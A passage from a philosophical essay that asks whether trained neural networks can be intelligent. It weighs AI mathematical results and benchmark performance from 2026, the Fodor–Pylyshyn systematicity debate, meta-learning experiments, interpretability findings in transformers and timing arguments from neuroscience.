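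One way to repair the proof might be to show that some human behaviour is unlearnable. For instance, people can encrypt messages with pen and paper, and nobody can learn to predict a well-encrypted message without the key. Guerzhoy replies that such a task is neither natural nor interesting if the key is missing from the data, and that learning may become much easier if the data include people's intermediate steps. A repair would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has.

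A proof that learning human-like cognition is computationally intractable would also have to account for inductive biases, the assumptions a learning method uses to generalize from data. No bias suits every source of data, so a method that must handle all of them fails. But the right bias for a particular source can make a hopeless search feasible, as convolution did for photographs. Nobody has proved that no suitable bias exists for human cognition, or that engineers will find one. Guerzhoy, who disputes the 2024 claim of intractability, says explicitly that he has not proved the opposite.

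In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (2026), he adds that proofs of this kind rest on assumptions about hard problems, such as P ≠ NP, which most experts believe but have not proved. He also points out that physical processes on Earth did produce creatures that use language. Someone who thinks that no feasible process could do this must either give up those assumptions or treat human beings as an astronomically unlikely accident. This is a strong argument against the claim that no process could produce human-like minds. It gives weaker support to premise 4, because evolution had billions of years and did not work by imitating samples of human behaviour.

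## What trained networks can do in 2026, and what that shows

General proofs about what learning can achieve matter less once somebody has trained a network that does the thing in question. In the same way, flying an aeroplane across a field refutes the claim that heavy machines cannot fly, even if nobody yet understands the aerodynamics.

1. Intelligence is the ability to solve varied and new problems, to learn, and to reason.
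2. Some trained network reliably has this ability.
3. So a network can be intelligent.

Step 1 is the working definition, and step 2 is a factual claim. If step 2 is true, premises 3 and 4 of the main argument hold for the abilities in question, since someone has already built and trained the network. Step 2 would also support premises 1 and 2, because the network runs on silicon and reaches its answers by computing, but it would not support premise 5, because the network might solve problems quite differently from a brain.

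A network that keeps solving new problems cannot be working like Block's lookup machine, because no physical machine could store the table.

### Open problems and hard exams

Mathematics offers the best evidence for step 2, because nobody knows the answer to an open problem in advance and a computer can check a proof. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results that an internal version of its model Astra had found on ten problems, in fields from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. On October 6 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated one argument and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after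 releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, appeared in November. A formula estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number, and the hypothesis limits how far the estimate can be from the true count. For one million, the estimate is about 78,628, which is about 130 more than the true count of 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this difference can be at most about 550.

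Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out that people then only need to check that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians had in mind.

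The proof is 17 million lines long. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers came to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but have no explanation of why, and people also expect a good mathematician to explain proofs.

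Models also score close to 100% on some tests that people designed to be too hard for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in interactive puzzles. MindStudio, a software company, notes that Astra took ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison were tested under less favourable conditions. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 called the result a real advance in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

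Exam scores are weaker evidence than proofs, partly because exams contain mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The official answer was wrong or physically impossible in 16 of them. A model that did the physics correctly would lose marks on those questions.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

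In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model had failed it while they were writing the test. They grouped the questions into 136 families, each with an original question that at least three out of four people had solved and three close variants.

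On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get a whole family right if it had to answer each of the four questions correctly four times. On this measure the five models averaged 86%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all sixteen answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It scored 92.4% because it kept failing the same few questions and almost never failed the others.

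Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged positions and directions in pictures or miscounted objects, often by one. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its score on families of mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55% to 97.5%, but its score on visual ones rose only from 67% to 70%.

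Professional work is another weakness. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard Epoch sets for its staff on any task.

These failures limit the claim in step 2, but lapses on easy questions don't refute it. People who tried the original questions with pen and paper but no calculator got 90.8% of them right. If their errors had fallen at random, a person with that accuracy would get sixteen in a row right only about 21% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, because nobody asked them to repeat their answers and people can take more care when it matters. Still, few would conclude from it that the volunteers lacked intelligence. The Epoch result is a better reason for caution, because work of that kind is closer to what people mean by varied problems than a list of short questions is.

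### Whether the models looked the answers up

Networks trained on trillions of words do sometimes find and restate what somebody has already written, and a sceptic might say that this is all they do. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its model had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard list of those problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in print, as Mentat's *The redemption proof* recounts. Kelly and colleagues found a related problem in 8% of wrong answers, where a model answered the familiar version of a question and overlooked the detail that the researchers had changed, or accepted a false premise.

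But a model cannot look up a solution that nobody has found. In May 2026, Bloom himself co-authored a paper verifying that an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model was general-purpose and not built specifically for mathematics.

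First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, tested more directly whether AI systems were retrieving known answers. Eleven leading mathematicians gave AI systems a week to solve ten problems from their own research that had never appeared online. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, judged that an internal model had probably solved at least five, after first claiming six.

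A subtler objection is that the solutions are new but the method isn't. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao's view that models solved Erdős problems by quickly searching and recombining existing techniques. They add that some of these problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. They wrote this before the Riemann proof, and many mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis. Recombining known techniques to prove something nobody could prove before also counts as solving a new problem, and human mathematicians often do it.

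The number of failed attempts also matters. After OpenAI's ten results in the summer, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that the company had not said how many other problems its model had tried and failed to solve. For the October release, the success rate was about one in eleven. Guessing would almost never succeed, because a proof is a long chain of steps that must all be right.

### Skills in odd places

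Another objection is that networks are too uneven to count as intelligent. A system that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis but miscounts mugs may seem to have a collection of separate tricks. The usual reply is that people are uneven too. For example, when Kelly and colleagues asked people about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty. Three out of four also left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

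The counter-reply, based on the same data, is that people and models tend to make mistakes on different kinds of questions. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions (76% correct) and best on pictures (84%), while models scored 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions and 83% on pictures. The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories can be compared, and that order was reversed. Among narrower categories, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. Models almost always got logical deduction right, although it was the hardest category for people.

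People can reasonably assume that someone who follows a difficult proof can also count the mugs on a table. The same assumption isn't safe for a model, which is a good reason to test models on each kind of task before relying on them. It is a weaker reason to deny that they are intelligent, because most of their errors on easy questions came from misreading pictures, and a person can see poorly and still be good at mathematics.

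The different pattern of errors counts against premise 5, since Marr told procedures apart by comparing their mistakes. If people and networks find opposite things hard, they probably use different procedures, at least for the tasks in this test.

### The network, the checker and the people

A third objection is that networks did not do any of this alone. In Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one in which two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. People prepared the manuscripts for OpenAI's ten results together with the model, which then translated each argument into Lean. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models depend heavily on people to set their tasks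 and to judge and correct their work.

How much this matters depends on who or what supplied the help. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof but does not propose one, so most of the credit for a new proof belongs to whatever wrote it, just as mathematicians keep the credit for theorems they prove using paper and computers. If the intelligent system is the network and the checker together, as the systems reply to Searle would allow, it still consists entirely of computation because the checker is also a program. Premises 1 and 2 then gain as much support as before.

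Help from people is different, because the work of a team that includes a person does not show what a network can do by itself. The Riemann proof is therefore weaker evidence for step 2 than its fame suggests, since a mathematician steered the search. First Proof and the Erdős disproof are better evidence, because the models had to produce whole arguments for problems that others had stated. People still chose the problems, but choosing a problem is a separate ability from solving it, so this does not count against the models' ability to solve them.

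Kelly and colleagues removed most outside help from their exam by giving each model one question at a time, with no search engine, no way to run programs and no extra instructions. The success rates on single tries therefore measure what the networks themselves can do, though only on easy questions.

### Whether AI already has human-level intelligence

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, took the argument from performance further in February 2026. Their comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, concluded that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They started from the Turing test and argued that today's systems would have satisfied Turing. The best systems can do many of the things clever people do, and they are not confined to one kind of problem. The philosophy site Daily Nous reports, in *Is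 Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that Chen and colleagues also asked for comparisons that don't favour humans.

Their claim is stronger than step 2. An animal can be intelligent without being as intelligent as a person, and so could a network.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that success on tests is not general intelligence. The term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and they accused Chen's side of redefining it. They also argued that similar behaviour can have very different causes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen, but nobody took this as evidence of flexible reasoning. In a more recent study, language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but they answered confidently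 when the evidence was thin, while people tended to withhold judgment.

The pigeons are a poor comparison because they passed only one test, while a language model can write a program, translate a letter and prove a theorem. The news study is stronger evidence because it found a failure of judgment, and knowing when the evidence is too weak is part of reasoning well. But a difference in causes alone counts against premise 5, as does the pattern of errors on easy questions. It doesn't settle whether the models are intelligent in their own way.

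*Nature* also published a reply by Alfredo Vannacci, *AI and the human mind* (2026), which objects to comparing people and language models by their outputs as if both were black boxes. Vannacci argues that only the human mind is a black box. Engineers know that language models produce their outputs by statistical optimisation to predict tokens, and he thinks this explains what the models do without any need to call them intelligent. In his view, to establish AGI, someone would have to find behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

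A functionalist will reject that standard. On premise 1, a system is intelligent because it has the right kind of mechanism, so describing the mechanism cannot show that the intelligence is missing. Vannacci's description is also incomplete. Engineers trained the network to predict tokens, but that doesn't explain how it found a particular proof. The standard also implies that if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by the mechanisms of the brain, people would no longer count as intelligent. Vannacci could answer that people count regardless, because the concept of intelligence comes from them in the first place. But then a machine could count as intelligent only while its mechanism was unexplained, which has little to do with how well it thinks.

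The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the question more than the answer, and notes that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to AGI as if the two were the same. People do use the term AGI in different senses. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that some now define it by the share of economically useful work a system can do. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's leaders declared that AGI had arrived.

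The dispute becomes more definite if we list what the highest human achievements require and check whether networks have each one. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) suggests that symphonies and complex scientific theories depend on language along with invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness. The mathematics that networks produced in 2026 is evidence that a system can manage some invention and complex inference without a body. This is not conclusive, because the networks learned from text written by people with bodies, and new mathematics may require less experience of the physical world than a new theory in biology.

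## Whether networks can explain structured thought

Trained networks now solve problems that nobody had solved before, but premise 6 also requires a network's computation to explain intelligence. The most persistent objection is that thought is built from parts according to rules, and a network's units and weights seem to contain neither those parts nor those rules. Supporters of classical architectures, which apply rules to structured symbols, raised this objection in the 1980s, first about English verb endings and then about whole thoughts.

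### Learning the past tense

English-speaking children learn past tenses in three overlapping stages. At first a child uses a few common verbs, most of them irregular, and gets them right: came, got, gave, looked, needed, took, went. Later she uses many more verbs, most of them regular, and starts to make mistakes like "comed" or "camed" on words she used to get right. She can also form past tenses for verbs she has never heard. If an experimenter persuades her that "rick" describes an action, she will say that somebody "ricked". Over several years the correct irregular forms return, and she goes on adding "-ed" to new verbs.

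Many linguists took "ricked" as strong evidence that the child has learned a rule, even though she cannot state it. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), proposed that a mechanism can behave as a rule describes without containing the rule. They compared such a mechanism to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, although nothing in the wax specifies the pattern.

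Their network had a single layer of adjustable weights connecting units for the sound of a verb to units for the sound of its past tense. It represented a word by its overlapping triples of sounds. With # for a word boundary, "walk" becomes #-w-aw, w-aw-k and aw-k-#. Each unit stood for phonetic features of such triples. All the weights started at 0 and changed by Rosenblatt's perceptron rule.

Training began with a set in which irregular verbs were common and moved on to 460 verbs, most of them regular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the network learned their past tenses in about 200 rounds of training and did fairly well on verbs it had not seen. It learned patterns among the irregular verbs, such as send/sent and build/built. As regular verbs came to dominate the training, it also made errors like "broked", as children do, which went away with more training.

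In 1988 Pinker and Prince's *On Language and Connectionism* made eight objections to the model. Some concern the triples. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "algal" and "algalgal", which contain the same triples, so the network represents them identically. The network could also learn to form a past tense by reversing the verb, since it would only have to link each triple to its mirror image, but no human language has such a rule. Because the input is only a verb's sound, "ring" and "wring" must get the same past tense, although one becomes "rang" and the other "wrung". Pinker and Prince also denied that the network's "broked" errors explained the children's. They argued that the network made these errors because its trainers had changed the mix of verbs, and that children go through no such change.

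The model also did badly on some new regular verbs. A rule that adds "-ed" to any verb works however strange the verb sounds, but a network that has only learned to link sounds to sounds has little basis for handling a verb unlike any in its training. Pinker and Prince concluded that the facts about past tenses are good evidence for rules in the mind.

Several of these faults are specific to this network. Engineers could change the sound code, add hidden units or supply a verb's meaning along with its sound. Some of the evidence about people also counts against rules. McClelland and Patterson pointed out that, on the usual account of rules, children should acquire the regular past tense suddenly and apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning. In fact, they acquire it gradually, and both sound and meaning affect how people use it. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012)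 thought it unclear which side had won the debate, but found that researchers in many areas of language had adopted the model's core ideas.

Pinker and Prince named three ways connectionism could affect theories of rules and symbols. In "implementational" connectionism, networks supply the basic operations from which a brain builds rules and symbols, and theories of rules survive mostly intact. In "eliminative" connectionism, which Rumelhart and McClelland favoured for the past tense, rules are only a rough summary of what a network does. In "revisionist" connectionism, the mind uses something like symbols, but research on networks shows that these symbols and operations differ from the ones linguists and logicians had assumed.

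### The argument from systematicity

Adding an ending to a verb takes very little structure, so the past tense was unlikely to settle whether networks can explain structured thought. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, also from 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn made a more general argument from systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think one thought can also think its rearrangements.

1. Thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John.
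2. A classical architecture explains this, because it builds both thoughts from the same parts in the same way.
3. Being a network does not explain it, because a network could have a state for one of the thoughts and none for the other.
4. The only known way to make a network reliably systematic is to have it carry out a classical architecture.
5. So either networks fail to explain thought, or they show only how a brain implements a classical system.

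To support the first step, they asked readers to imagine learning English from an enormous phrase book. You could learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, which is never true of a native speaker. They thought animals were similar, and that an animal able to learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

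Reasoning is also systematic. A person who concludes from "John and Mary went to the store" that John went to the store will draw the same conclusion when the sentence lists three or four people. A classical system can handle all these cases with one operation that detaches a name from a list. A network could have separate units for each sentence, with connections that yield the conclusion for two people and for four but not for three.

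A connectionist might decide to build only networks that can think both that John loves the girl and that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that "It's not enough just to stipulate systematicity", and that the theory must also name a mechanism that makes every mind systematic.

They did not deny that a network could be intelligent. They accepted that a network can implement a classical system, as the theorems about automata and Turing machines imply, so their argument challenges premise 6 rather than premise 3. If the mind is a classical system running on a network, then the weights and activations explain how the brain runs the program, much as transistors explain how a laptop runs a word processor, but the symbols explain thinking itself.

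### Binding names to roles

Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, accepted that systematicity follows almost automatically from using symbols but takes ingenuity to get from a network. He proposed a method called the tensor product, in which a network represents a thought by attaching each part (a "filler") to its job in the thought (a "role").

Suppose the network represents each filler and each role by two activations:

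- John = (1, 2) and Mary = (3, 1)
- lover = (0.6, 0.8) and loved = (0.8, −0.6)

To bind a name to a role, the network multiplies each number in the name by each number in the role, which gives two pairs of numbers. It then adds up the results for the whole sentence. Adding the names together without their roles would give (4, 3) regardless of who loves whom.

| Step | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
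| John as lover | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 |
| Mary as loved | 2.4, −1.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Sum: "John loves Mary" | 3.0, −1.0 | 2.0, 1.0 |
| Mary as lover | 1.8, 2.4 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| John as loved | 0.8, −0.6 | 1.6, −1.2 |
| Sum: "Mary loves John" | 2.6, 1.8 | 2.2, −0.4 |

The two sentences now have different activations. To find the lover in the first one, the network multiplies each pair by the lover role and adds up:

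(3.0 × 0.6) + (−1.0 × 0.8) = 1.0
(2.0 × 0.6) + (1.0 × 0.8) = 2.0

The answer is (1, 2), which is John. The same sums on the second sentence give (3, 1), which is Mary. This works because the products of the two roles cancel, (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.8 × −0.6) = 0, so the name in the other role drops out. Each sum is a weighted sum, which an ordinary unit can compute using the role's numbers as its weights. A full version would also have a role for the verb and need longer lists of numbers to keep the three roles separate.

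A network built like this can represent "Mary loves John" whenever it can represent "John loves Mary", since any filler can go with any role. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the network's representation does not actually contain the parts. In the written sentence, "John" is a part that a process can act on, but the network represents "John loves Mary" as the numbers 3, −1, 2 and 1, which do not include John's pair, (1, 2). One can answer that a process that recovers John by a fixed weighted sum does respond to John, just as someone who picks out one note in a chord responds to that note, although the sound wave has no separate part for it.

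Tensor products also require many numbers. If fillers and roles each have 100 numbers, a simple sentence needs 10,000. Binding that whole sentence to a role in a larger one, such as "Bill hopes that John loves Mary", multiplies the total by 100 again. Smolensky's method also satisfies the argument from systematicity by design more than it refutes it, since an engineer has to decide that the network will bind fillers to roles.

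### Whether symbols guarantee systematicity

*Explaining Systematicity* (Aizawa, 1997) agrees that connectionism as such does not explain systematicity, but argues that classical architectures also fail the standard Fodor and Pylyshyn set. In its main example, as restated by Eponon and colleagues, a Turing machine has symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears, and combines them into complex expressions. Its program allows it to write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the reversed sentences. The machine is therefore not systematic, even though it uses structured symbols.

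Someone could add the assumption that the mind's program has no such gaps. Aizawa compared this with Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun and planets circle the Earth. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun, and Ptolemy could account for this only by assuming that their motions stay in line with the Sun's. Copernicus's theory needs no extra assumption, because both planets orbit closer to the Sun than we do. Classicists and connectionists are both in Ptolemy's position, since each must add an assumption to explain why minds are systematic.

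In a paper also titled *Explaining Systematicity*, one of the researchers whose network Aizawa had criticised replied that many accepted scientific explanations would fail such a strict standard. *Classicalism and Cognitive Architecture* argues that "thought is systematic" can be made precise in several plausible ways, and that classical architectures entail some of these versions but not others.

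Defenders of Fodor and Pylyshyn can fall back on the weaker claim that systematicity comes more naturally to classical systems. A classical system with gaps in what it can represent needs extra rules to keep some names out of some positions, so the simplest classical system has no gaps. This reply is reasonable and leaves symbols with a real advantage, but only one of degree. Networks could match it if ordinary training usually produced systematic ones.

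### Practising on many small languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tried to show that training can make a neural network generalize systematically, as people do. They first measured how systematic people are, a question earlier writers had mostly addressed through thought experiments.

Participants learned a tiny invented language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured discs. Four of the words each name a colour. In one version, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. Three more words are instructions:

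- "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red red red.
- "blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green.
- "kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red.

Participants saw 14 examples and then worked out 10 new sentences, with the examples still on the screen. One of the hardest kinds of sentence combines two instructions. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", the part before "kiki" means green red green and the part after it means blue. "Kiki" swaps the two parts, so the answer is blue green red green.

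The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated language, a few examples and some questions. The meaning of "dax" kept changing, so the network had to get better at working out a new language from examples. They call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. They then froze the weights and gave the network the language that people had learned, which they had kept out of the training.

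| Measure | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that translated word by word, one disc per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |

These figures come from answers sampled from the network's probabilities. When the network always gave its most probable answer, it got everything right. Random guessing would produce a correct row of two discs less than 3% of the time.

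The close match in scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lake and Baroni deliberately mixed human-like errors into the training answers at roughly the rate people made them. A network that learned the training data well would therefore score about 80%. A program given the correct rules and the same typical errors predicted people's answers about equally well. It is more telling that the network could be perfectly systematic at all. On an older test, in which a network sees the command "jump" only by itself and must then obey commands such as "jump around right twice", an ordinary transformer failed 99% of the time and one trained by meta-learning failed 0.2% of the time.

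Lake and Baroni reported that, on the same family of tests, their method failed every time the answers had to be longer than those in training or the sentences had new and more complex structures. They also accepted that children do not learn by working through thousands of invented grammars, though children may still get better at combining words through practice.

### Rules just outside the training

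In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (June 2026), Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the published network on 100 new, randomly generated sentences. They kept the same language and examples, and tried each sentence with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 sentences, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

The network's accuracy changed when one colour was swapped for another, which should make no difference to someone who has grasped the rules. On one difficult sentence pattern, its accuracy was 62% when it had to use green in a new way and 16% when the colour was yellow. The order of the examples carries no information, but shuffling them raised these figures to 73% and 41%.

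Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the meaning of the word for "three times". In Lake and Baroni's training languages, an instruction always produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn a word for "repeat" with any number in that range, though it did worse as the number rose. It could not learn "repeat nine times" or "repeat once", the latter of which only means leaving the colour as it is. When they trained a new network without any instructions that produced four discs, it could not reliably learn such instructions either, despite having practised on three and five.

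Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that 179 of the 200 languages Lake and Baroni used to check the network during development had combinations of rules that also occurred in training, with different words. Even so, the network got only 41%, 52% and 54% of the answers right on three of these languages. In the worst case, it mixed up the words for "twice" and "three times".

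Neither group tested people on the new sentences. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would manage them, and someone who understands "repeat three times" would almost certainly understand "repeat once". The results are good evidence that this network had not learned the general idea of repeating something. They are weaker evidence about networks in general, because this one was very small and had been trained only with coloured discs.

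Larger networks are the better test, and the evidence about them has changed quickly. When Lake and Baroni gave their task to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, it got only 58% right. Eponon and colleagues cite a study in which models that could solve competition mathematics problems failed when they had to chain two primary-school problems together. But in 2026 networks wrote long proofs that the proof checker Lean accepted, and Lean rejects a proof if a single symbol is in the wrong place. A system that could handle "x divides y" but not "y divides x" would struggle to write such proofs. For practical purposes, networks can now behave systematically in at least one demanding field.

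Goodale and Mascarenhas would reply that a network can behave systematically without explaining systematicity. They imagine minds whose language has just four sentences: a loves a, a loves b, b loves a, and b loves b. The simplest network might store these as an unstructured list, like Block's lookup table. It would behave perfectly, but a list of four items is no more natural than a list of three, so it would not explain why every one of these minds has all four sentences. To explain that, one has to notice that the sentences are built from two names and a relation.

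Lake and Baroni have the beginnings of an explanation, which is that practice on systematic tasks tends to produce systematic networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for a mechanism of just this kind. But the networks became systematic only in the ways they had practiced, and human systematicity seems to extend further.

### Symbols for the problem, networks for the procedure

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile symbolic and neural network accounts of thought using Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it follows. They argue that grammar, logic and arithmetic describe the problems minds have to solve, while networks better describe the procedure, which approximates the symbolic solution without quite reproducing it.

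Their main evidence is that networks now do things people once cited as proof that the mind uses symbols. For example, about 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. They also point to errors that people and language models share. Both are worse at judging whether an argument is valid when they already have a view about its conclusion, a mistake that a pure symbol system that ignored content would not make. They accept that networks are still less systematic than people in some ways. For example, a misspelling or a change in capitalization can alter what a model does.

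If they are right, either kind of system could produce a person's ability to think both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John, so this ability is no longer evidence about the procedure in her brain. This weakens the classical case but doesn't show that the brain is a network of the relevant kind, so it only removes an objection to premise 5.

The proposal also has a gap, as Goodale and Mascarenhas's argument shows. A symbolic description of the problem specifies what a systematic mind would do but doesn't explain why minds are systematic. Griffiths and colleagues answer that networks acquire these abilities by training on data that symbolic systems generated, such as language, computer code and mathematics. This is a good explanation for language models, but it doesn't explain why people are systematic, since people produced the language, code and mathematics in the first place.

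Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that a successful network merely implements a classical system. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested this in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, using an experiment in which people learn a made-up adjective. Participants see objects that vary in size, colour and shape, guess which ones are "wudsy", and find out whether they were right. The rule might be "blue", or "blue or small, but not both", or "the only medium-sized object in its set". Until then, the best models of how people learn such rules were programs that start with a stock of logical concepts and weigh possible combinations of them.

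Across four experiments, language models matched human behaviour at least as well as these programs, though nobody had built logical concepts into the models. The models' predictions about which rules people infer also differed from the programs', so the models are probably not running the same programs in another form. These results support the view that networks can provide a rival theory of how people reason, at least in tasks involving small sets of coloured shapes.

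### Symbol-like parts inside language models

Researchers can also look inside a network to find out whether it merely implements a symbol system. Each layer of a transformer runs the attention step several times in parallel, with different learned weights, and each of these is called an attention head. Griffiths and colleagues describe several cases where researchers have worked out what particular heads do.

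"Induction heads" copy patterns from earlier in the text. When the current word has occurred before, they find what followed it and make the model more likely to produce that again. They do this largely regardless of which words are involved, much as a rule with a variable would. Other heads work in combination. For example, a reader would expect "Mary" to follow "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In one model, researchers found that some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name.

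In 2025 Taylor Webb, one of Griffiths's co-authors, and another group of colleagues traced something closer to a symbol system in a large language model. They gave the model sequences that follow an abstract pattern, such as "cup moon cup, rope fish rope, lamp door", where the next word should be "lamp". They found three steps in the model's computation.

1. Heads in the early layers represent each word by its place in the pattern, so that "cup", "rope" and "lamp" all count as A, and "moon", "fish" and "door" as B.
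2. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern over these labels: after A, B comes A.
3. Heads in the late layers look up which word A now stands for, and the model produces "lamp".

The labels work like variables, which classicists had long said networks lack. The labels formed on their own while the model learned to predict text.

Researchers have also extracted "function vectors" from models. They show a model a few pairs of opposites, such as "hot, cold", record the resulting activations, and add them to the model's activations while it processes an unrelated text. The model then tends to produce the opposite of the next word it meets. The instruction "give the opposite" is therefore a part that can be moved and applied to new material, like an operation in a classical system. This is strong evidence because the researchers changed the activations and saw the behaviour change with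 them.

However, these parts are less exact than the rules of formal logic. The arrangement that handles John and Mary breaks down after small grammatical changes to the sentence that people barely notice. Of Pinker and Prince's possible outcomes, this best fits the revisionist one. The model has something like symbols and operations on them, but they are approximate and depend on context, and researchers had to discover them instead of deriving them from a theory of language.

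The same findings suggest an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a mechanism. If training on ordinary text reliably produces heads that treat words as values of a variable, the network will handle rearrangements because of how it works, not because someone stipulated it. So far researchers have shown this for models trained on trillions of words. According to Griffiths and colleagues, networks trained on roughly as much language as a child hears do not yet have strong symbolic abilities, so nobody has shown that a child's mind could become systematic in this way.

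## Trained networks compared with brain activity

Premise 5 claims that the brain's intelligence comes from similar network computation. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in the speed of human thought and, increasingly, in recordings of brain activity. In most comparisons with brain recordings, researchers take a network trained on an ordinary task, such as naming the objects in photographs, without any brain data. They then check whether its activations match the activity recorded from a brain given the same material.

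### The hundred-step argument

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard compared how quickly neurons respond with how quickly people perform mental tasks. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and a person can recognise a face in roughly half a second. At five milliseconds a step, that leaves time for only about 100 steps in sequence. The AI programs of the day needed millions of steps for comparable tasks, so the brain cannot be running such a program one step at a time. It must do many things at once, as a network does.

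Later experiments left even less time. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and two colleagues showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked whether there was an animal in them. Electrodes on the scalp recorded different brain activity for the two kinds of picture about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared. If each stage of neurons needs ten milliseconds, there is time for about fifteen stages, including those in the eye.

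Ilya Sutskever used the same idea in a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. He said that a large network with ten layers can do anything that a person can do in a fraction of a second. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. Real neurons are slow, so in a fraction of a second a signal can pass through only a few of them in a row.
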